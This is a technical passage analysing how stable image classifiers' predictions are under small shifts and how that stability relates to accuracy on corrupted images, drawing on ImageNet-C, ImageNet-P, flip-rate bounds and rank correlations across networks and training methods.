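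One of the six methods was adversarial logit pairing. Two others, clean logit pairing and clean logit squeezing, were simpler relatives of it. Clean logit pairing uses no attacked pictures, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes clean logit squeezing as a penalty on the size of the scores. The remaining three were weight decay, which penalizes large weights; label smoothing, which trains the classifier toward slightly less than full certainty; and a separate yes-or-no output for each class.

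The largest improvements were 1.3% for VGG19 with clean logit squeezing, 1.2% for ResNet-152 with weight decay, 1% for VGG19 with clean logit pairing and 0.8% for MobileNet with adversarial logit pairing. With 72 combinations of technique and architecture, a few could improve by about a point by chance. Gains of this size would matter if they were reliable, because the best networks lost only about 3% of their correct answers.

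A network can also reduce some of these penalties without making its predictions any steadier. If it halves all its scores, the distance between the scores for two frames halves too. But the margins also halve, so the predictions and the number of flips stay the same.

The trials predate AugMix and Noisy Student, so they don't rule out an effect of those methods on video. Taori and colleagues found that EfficientNet-L2 did better on the worst frames than its accuracy predicted, which suggests that Noisy Student's benefit extends to real footage.

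### Changes to a finished network

Developers can also add a consistency penalty after the main training. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. LoRA trains small additional weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper tests whether answers flip when the question is reworded and the image stays the same, so it is only indirect evidence about small image changes. Flips fell from 23 to 7 out of 158 yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions, which is too small to show whether the extra training made the model less accurate.

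Averaging several predictions requires no training. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran ResNet-50 on five crops of each picture (the four corners and the centre) and on the mirror image of each crop, then averaged the ten sets of probabilities. This made the network more accurate, but the mCE improved no more than the higher accuracy would explain, and the method needs ten times as many runs of the network. Averaging might also steady the predictions, because a small shift affects each crop differently, but they report no flip rate for it.

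A system can also leave the predictions as they are and identify those that are unlikely to flip. Kalita and Singh devised a statistical certificate that limits the share of images that are certified but whose predictions still flip. With the limit set at 5%, it certified 23.2% of images on average, and 0.02% of all images were certified but had a prediction that flipped. The networks were right on 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the rest. A triage tool could act on the certified cases and refer the others to a person, but it would have to refer more than three quarters of all cases.

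## Is stability separate from accuracy on corrupted images?

AugMix and NoisyMix made networks both more stable and more accurate on corrupted images. But stability training slightly reduced prediction flips while raising the corruption error, and adversarial training greatly reduced a ResNet-50's flips but made it less accurate on corrupted images.

Stability and accuracy on corrupted images could be separate in three senses. The weakest is that their definitions differ, which they do, since only accuracy depends on the correct labels. A stronger sense is that a network's score on one doesn't determine its score on the other. The strongest is that the two scores vary independently among the networks people actually build. Height and shoe size are separate in the first two senses but not the third, because taller people tend to have larger feet.

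### How many flips accuracy allows

Suppose a classifier is right on a share a of the original images and a share b of the altered copies, and let r be the share of images on which it is right both times. Each image has one correct label, so a right answer and a wrong one always differ. The classifier therefore flips on every image that it gets right only once, which is a share of a + b − 2r. It never flips on the images that it gets right twice. The share of flips F must then satisfy

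$$a+b-2r\;\le\;F\;\le\;1-r .$$

The value of r can't be larger than the smaller of a and b, and it can't be smaller than a + b − 1 or than zero. Putting in these extremes gives limits that depend only on the two accuracies:

$$|a-b|\;\le\;F\;\le\;\min(1,\;2-a-b).$$

| Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on copies | Fewest possible flips | Most possible flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 0% | 4% |
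| 76% | 76% | 0% | 48% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 76% | 39% | 37% | 85% |

A classifier with high accuracy on both versions must therefore be stable, but a stable classifier can still be inaccurate. The second row roughly describes ResNet-50 on one-pixel shifts. Its flip probability on ImageNet-P's translate sequences was 4.8%, a tenth of the maximum, so a researcher could have inferred very little about its stability from its accuracy alone.

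The last row uses ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images and on ImageNet-C. A corruption that lowers accuracy this much must change at least 37% of the predictions, so the drop in accuracy already shows much of the instability. A one-pixel shift hardly changes accuracy, so the lower limit is close to zero. Counting flips therefore adds the most information when the changes to the image are small.

These limits apply only to the images used to measure accuracy. A classifier's 98% accuracy on foggy photographs doesn't limit how often its prediction changes when a clear photograph is shifted by one pixel. A network that works well on foggy photographs will probably work well on clear ones too, but that is a fact about real networks and doesn't follow from the definitions.

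The two properties can also vary independently in principle. A network could be wrong on the same 24% of images before and after a shift. If it always repeats its wrong answer, its prediction never changes. If it picks one of two wrong answers at random each time, its prediction changes on average for half of those images, or 12% of the total. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, and so is its accuracy on corrupted images if it behaves the same way on them.

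### Seven networks on two benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in 2019 that corruption and perturbation robustness "track distinct concepts". They wrote this in the caption of a plot of top-5 distances, and their results for flips support it less strongly. These are their scores for seven networks trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | mFR | mT5D |
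|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 112.6 | 112.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 58.0 | 78.3 |

A rank correlation measures how well two scores agree on the order of the networks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n networks whose places in the two orders differ by $d_i$, it is

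$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich report no correlations, but they can be calculated from the table. Ranking the networks by mCE and by mFR gives the same order, except that ResNet-18 and VGG-19 swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/336, or 0.96. The rank correlation between mCE and mT5D is 0.82.

Both correlations depend heavily on which networks are in the table. AlexNet and SqueezeNet are far behind the others on every score, and without them the correlations fall to 0.90 and 0.50. Hendrycks and Dietterich also give scores for two DenseNets and two ResNeXts. Adding those four to the original seven raises the correlations to 0.99 and 0.95. Orhan's five networks, four of them trained on Instagram pictures, rank in the same order on mCE and mFR, and only one pair changes places on mT5D.

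Clean accuracy could explain much of this agreement, because a more accurate network tends to do better on every test. Among the seven networks, clean error and mCE each have a rank correlation of 0.96 with mFR. But clean accuracy can't be the only common cause, because DenseNet-121 makes more errors on clean images than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) yet has a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and a slightly lower mFR (56.4 against 58.0).

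Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE adjusts for clean accuracy by measuring how much worse a network gets on corrupted images. It subtracts each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, then divides by the same difference for AlexNet. The seven networks are too few to settle whether stability and resistance to corruption are related, because the rank correlation between relative mCE and mFR is 0.04 among them but 0.75 with the DenseNets and ResNeXts included.

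### Movement and image quality

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P use different sets of perturbations as well as different ways of scoring a network. Six of ImageNet-P's perturbations (the noises, the blurs, snow and brightness) also appear in ImageNet-C. The other four are geometric, and the only similar one in ImageNet-C is a distortion that stretches small regions of the picture. Averaging Hendrycks and Dietterich's results separately for the two groups shows where the benchmarks' results differ.

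| Network | Corruption error, six shared types | Flip rate, same six types | Flip rate, four geometric types |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 102.0 | 120.0 | 101.5 |
| VGG-11 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 61.0 |
| VGG-19 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 51.0 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 79.3 | 72.7 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.3 | 76.7 | 67.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 63.0 | 50.3 |

On the six shared types, corruption error and flip rate rank the seven networks in the same order, although ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are nearly tied on flip rate. The geometric flip rates give a different order, and their rank correlation with corruption error is 0.82. In these data, the rankings differ mainly because the geometric tests change movement instead of image quality, and much less because flip rate compares predictions with each other instead of with labels.

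The VGG networks account for most of the separation between stability and accuracy on corrupted images. VGG-19 has a much higher mCE than ResNet-50 (88.9 against 76.7), but it is about as stable under geometric changes, and its predictions flip slightly less often on one-pixel shifts (4.5% against 4.8%). ResNet-18 does better than VGG-11 on corrupted images but is less stable under all four geometric changes. This fits the evidence on aliasing, since ResNets shrink some of their feature maps with one-pixel kernels, which cannot smooth the maps first. Shrinking without smoothing would cause flips when a picture moves, but it needn't matter much when the picture is foggy.

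Batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values to a standard mean and spread, had a similarly mixed effect. In VGG-19, it improved the mFR from 66.9 to 65.1 but worsened the top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that it made the network less robust to perturbations but more robust to corruptions. Of the two perturbation scores, only the top-5 distance supports the first claim. Both scores improved on the six shared types and got worse on the geometric ones. The average top-5 distance on the geometric types rose from 64.0 to 69.8, enough to outweigh the small gain on the shared types.

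This explanation fits multiscale networks less well. An ordinary convolutional network works from fine detail towards an overall view, layer by layer, while a multiscale network processes coarse and fine versions of the picture together in each layer. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Multigrid networks and MSDNets. Both were slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images (24.6% error against 23.9%), but their mCE was lower, at 73.3 and 73.6 compared with 76.7. The Multigrid network was especially good on noisy images.

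Hendrycks and Dietterich report that neither design was noticeably more stable. If accuracy under strong noise and stability under faint noise always went together, the Multigrid network's predictions should have flipped less often on at least the two noise perturbations. The paper gives no flip rates for these networks, so a small improvement on noise may not show up in the average over ten perturbations.

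Hendrycks and Dietterich warn against reading these cases as a trade-off. They point out that the larger DenseNets and ResNeXts improved on both benchmarks. Blurring before downsampling later improved ResNet-50 on both as well.

### Correlations between kinds of change

In 2019, Gu and colleagues measured how robust 24 networks were to changes between neighbouring video frames and to ten artificial changes, each at five strengths. They then calculated how the results correlated across networks.

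| Change | Correlation with video frames | With translation | With Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.97 | – | 0.65 |
| Colour saturation | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Hue | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.65 | – |
| Shot noise | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
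| Pixelation | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.26 |

A network that handles small shifts well almost always handles neighbouring video frames well too. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend shifts and colour changes as substitutes when no suitable video is available. Pixelation would not work as a substitute, because the networks that handled it best were no better than the others on video.

The table also gives reason to doubt that corruption accuracy is a single property. Robustness to Gaussian noise is more closely related to robustness to translation (0.65) than to pixelation (0.26), even though ImageNet-C includes both noise and pixelation. An average over 15 corruptions can hide such differences, so two networks with the same mCE may have very different weaknesses.

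These correlations don't directly compare stability with accuracy, because Gu and colleagues used the same score for every change, and that score excludes flips on images the network initially got wrong. A study that measured agreement between predictions could find different correlations.

Mixing pretrained networks with less accurate ones trained from scratch may also have inflated some of the figures. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with robustness to shifts, video and colour changes but not with robustness to the noisier distortions, as one would expect if accuracy caused part of the agreement.

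Gu and colleagues also disagreed with Hendrycks and Dietterich about whether more accurate networks resist corruption better, but most of this disagreement comes from their different scores. Relative mCE measures the net fall in accuracy, so images that a network newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong. Gu and colleagues count only the newly wrong ones.

### Different training for the same network

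Testing whether stability and corruption accuracy respond to training in the same way requires comparing training methods rather than architectures. Erichson and colleagues trained or collected ten versions of ResNet-50 with different training methods, including AugMix, NoisyMix, Mixup and adversarial training. The networks' rankings by ImageNet-C accuracy and by mFR have a correlation of only 0.37, but this rises to 0.73 without the adversarially trained network, so that one unusual method accounts for about half of the apparent independence.

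Clean accuracy does not predict the mFR of these ten networks. The rank correlation between higher accuracy and fewer flips is about −0.26, and it is still slightly negative (−0.08) without the adversarially trained network. The networks trained with CutMix and Puzzle Mix had the highest clean accuracy, but their predictions did not flip much less often than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy and stability rise together across architectures, but a change in training can improve one without changing the other.

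According to Erichson and colleagues, adversarial training protects a network against changes in fine detail but makes it more vulnerable to changes in coarse structure. They attribute the adversarially trained network's poor accuracy on corrupted images to this vulnerability, since many common corruptions affect coarse structure.

Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. Noise is the corruption with the most fine detail, so the adversarially trained network should do relatively well on it. But the averages with and without noise imply that it classified about 19% of noisy images correctly, compared with about 27% for the ordinary network. A simpler explanation is that the adversarially trained network was worse at classification in general. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 50% of its accuracy on clean ones, almost the same proportion as for the ordinary network (52%).

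*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest comparison of architectures. It trained 49 designs on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same image distortions, which removes some of the differences that complicate other studies. The same five networks ranked highest on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, with only fourth and fifth place swapped: ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3.

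Accuracy doesn't fully explain that agreement, because only three of the five were also among the five most accurate on clean images. The match is still weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five are ResNets or close relatives and may share strengths for reasons that don't apply to other designs. Tang and colleagues published the other networks' scores only as plots, without a correlation, so it's hard to tell whether the two benchmarks also agree below the top five.

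Their experiments with adversarial training show that the relationship also depends on the architecture. Convolutional networks had fewer flips but lower scores on ImageNet-C, as Erichson and colleagues also found. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers improved on both measures. MLP-Mixers exchange information between patches through small fully connected networks instead of attention. The next table shows a version of the method that trained on half attacked and half clean pictures.

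| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | ImageNet-C score, before and after | Mean flip probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 66.7%, 70.0% | 30.0, 42.3 | 9.9%, 4.7% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 62.6%, 68.3% | 26.6, 38.4 | 10.7%, 6.5% |
| ViT-B/16 with stronger distortions in training | 75.1%, 74.7% | 41.5, 48.5 | 6.6%, 3.8% |

A higher ImageNet-C score is better. Tang and colleagues define the score as 1 minus the mCE, but their 41.4 for an ordinary ResNet-50 would then mean an mCE of 58.6, far better than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured. The scores look more like average accuracy, which was 39.2% for ResNet-50 in Erichson and colleagues' tests. The comparison before and after training is valid either way.

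The first two networks also became more accurate on clean images, so their other gains might only reflect better training overall. In the third row, clean accuracy fell slightly, but flips dropped by about two fifths and the ImageNet-C score rose by 7 points, so higher clean accuracy can't explain those gains.

Other changes to training usually moved stability and accuracy on corrupted images in the same direction. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection of about 14 million pictures improved both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did the same for ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16, but its effect on convolutional networks was unclear.

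### Wrong answers, similar names and crowded pictures

A critic could accept these measurements and still argue that counting flips adds nothing important to measuring accuracy. On this view, a flip hardly matters if the network changed from one wrong answer to another, or if it switched between two nearly synonymous names or between two objects that are both in the picture.

The first objection is partly right, because wrong answers change more often than correct ones. The counts for Qwen3-VL-2B in *Same Answer, Different Representations* imply that cyclic shifts changed about 4% of the model's correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. About 420 of the roughly 1,740 changed answers went from one wrong answer to another.

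On multiple-choice questions, only about a quarter of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. The rest affected whether the user got a correct answer. The share of wrong-to-wrong changes could well be higher on ImageNet, where 1,000 classes give a network many more wrong answers to switch between. Gu and colleagues' score excludes such changes by starting only from correct answers, and their networks still failed on some neighbouring frames.

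Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that the questions on which a model changed its answer when the image moved were often the same ones on which it changed its answer when the question was reworded. Small models also tended to be unstable on the same questions as large ones. Some of the instability therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the question rather than from how a particular network handles shifts. That would link stability to accuracy within a single model, since hard questions lead to both errors and changed answers.

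Similar classes are a more serious problem for ImageNet-P, which counts a change from "Siberian husky" to "malamute" the same as one from "Siberian husky" to "fire engine". Its flip probability doesn't show how many flips are between similar classes. Researchers could find out by merging those classes and counting again. The two video studies of 2019 did something close to this by using broad categories. Both still found correct answers that became wrong within a fraction of a second, so confusion between similar classes can't be the whole explanation.

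Pictures with several objects affect the argument about limits as well. The upper limit on flips assumes that two different answers can't both be right, which is true only if each image has a single acceptable label. Suppose that a share m of images have more than one, and that an answer counts as correct if it matches any of them. A flip then requires either an error on one of the two versions or an image with several labels, so

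$$F\;\le\;\min(1,\;2-a-b+m).$$

In Shankar and colleagues' YTBB-Robust test set, 41% of the anchor frames needed more than one label. With that share, a classifier that was 98% accurate on both versions of each image could flip on up to 45% of images, compared with at most 4% if every image had only one correct label. Most of those flips would be between two correct labels, such as "person" and "dog", but they would still bother someone who wanted a steady label on a video.

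Frames with more than one correct label can't explain all of the failures on video either, since Shankar and colleagues still found failures when they accepted any correct label. Nobody has corrected ImageNet-P's flip counts in this way, so the share of its flips that are real errors is unknown.
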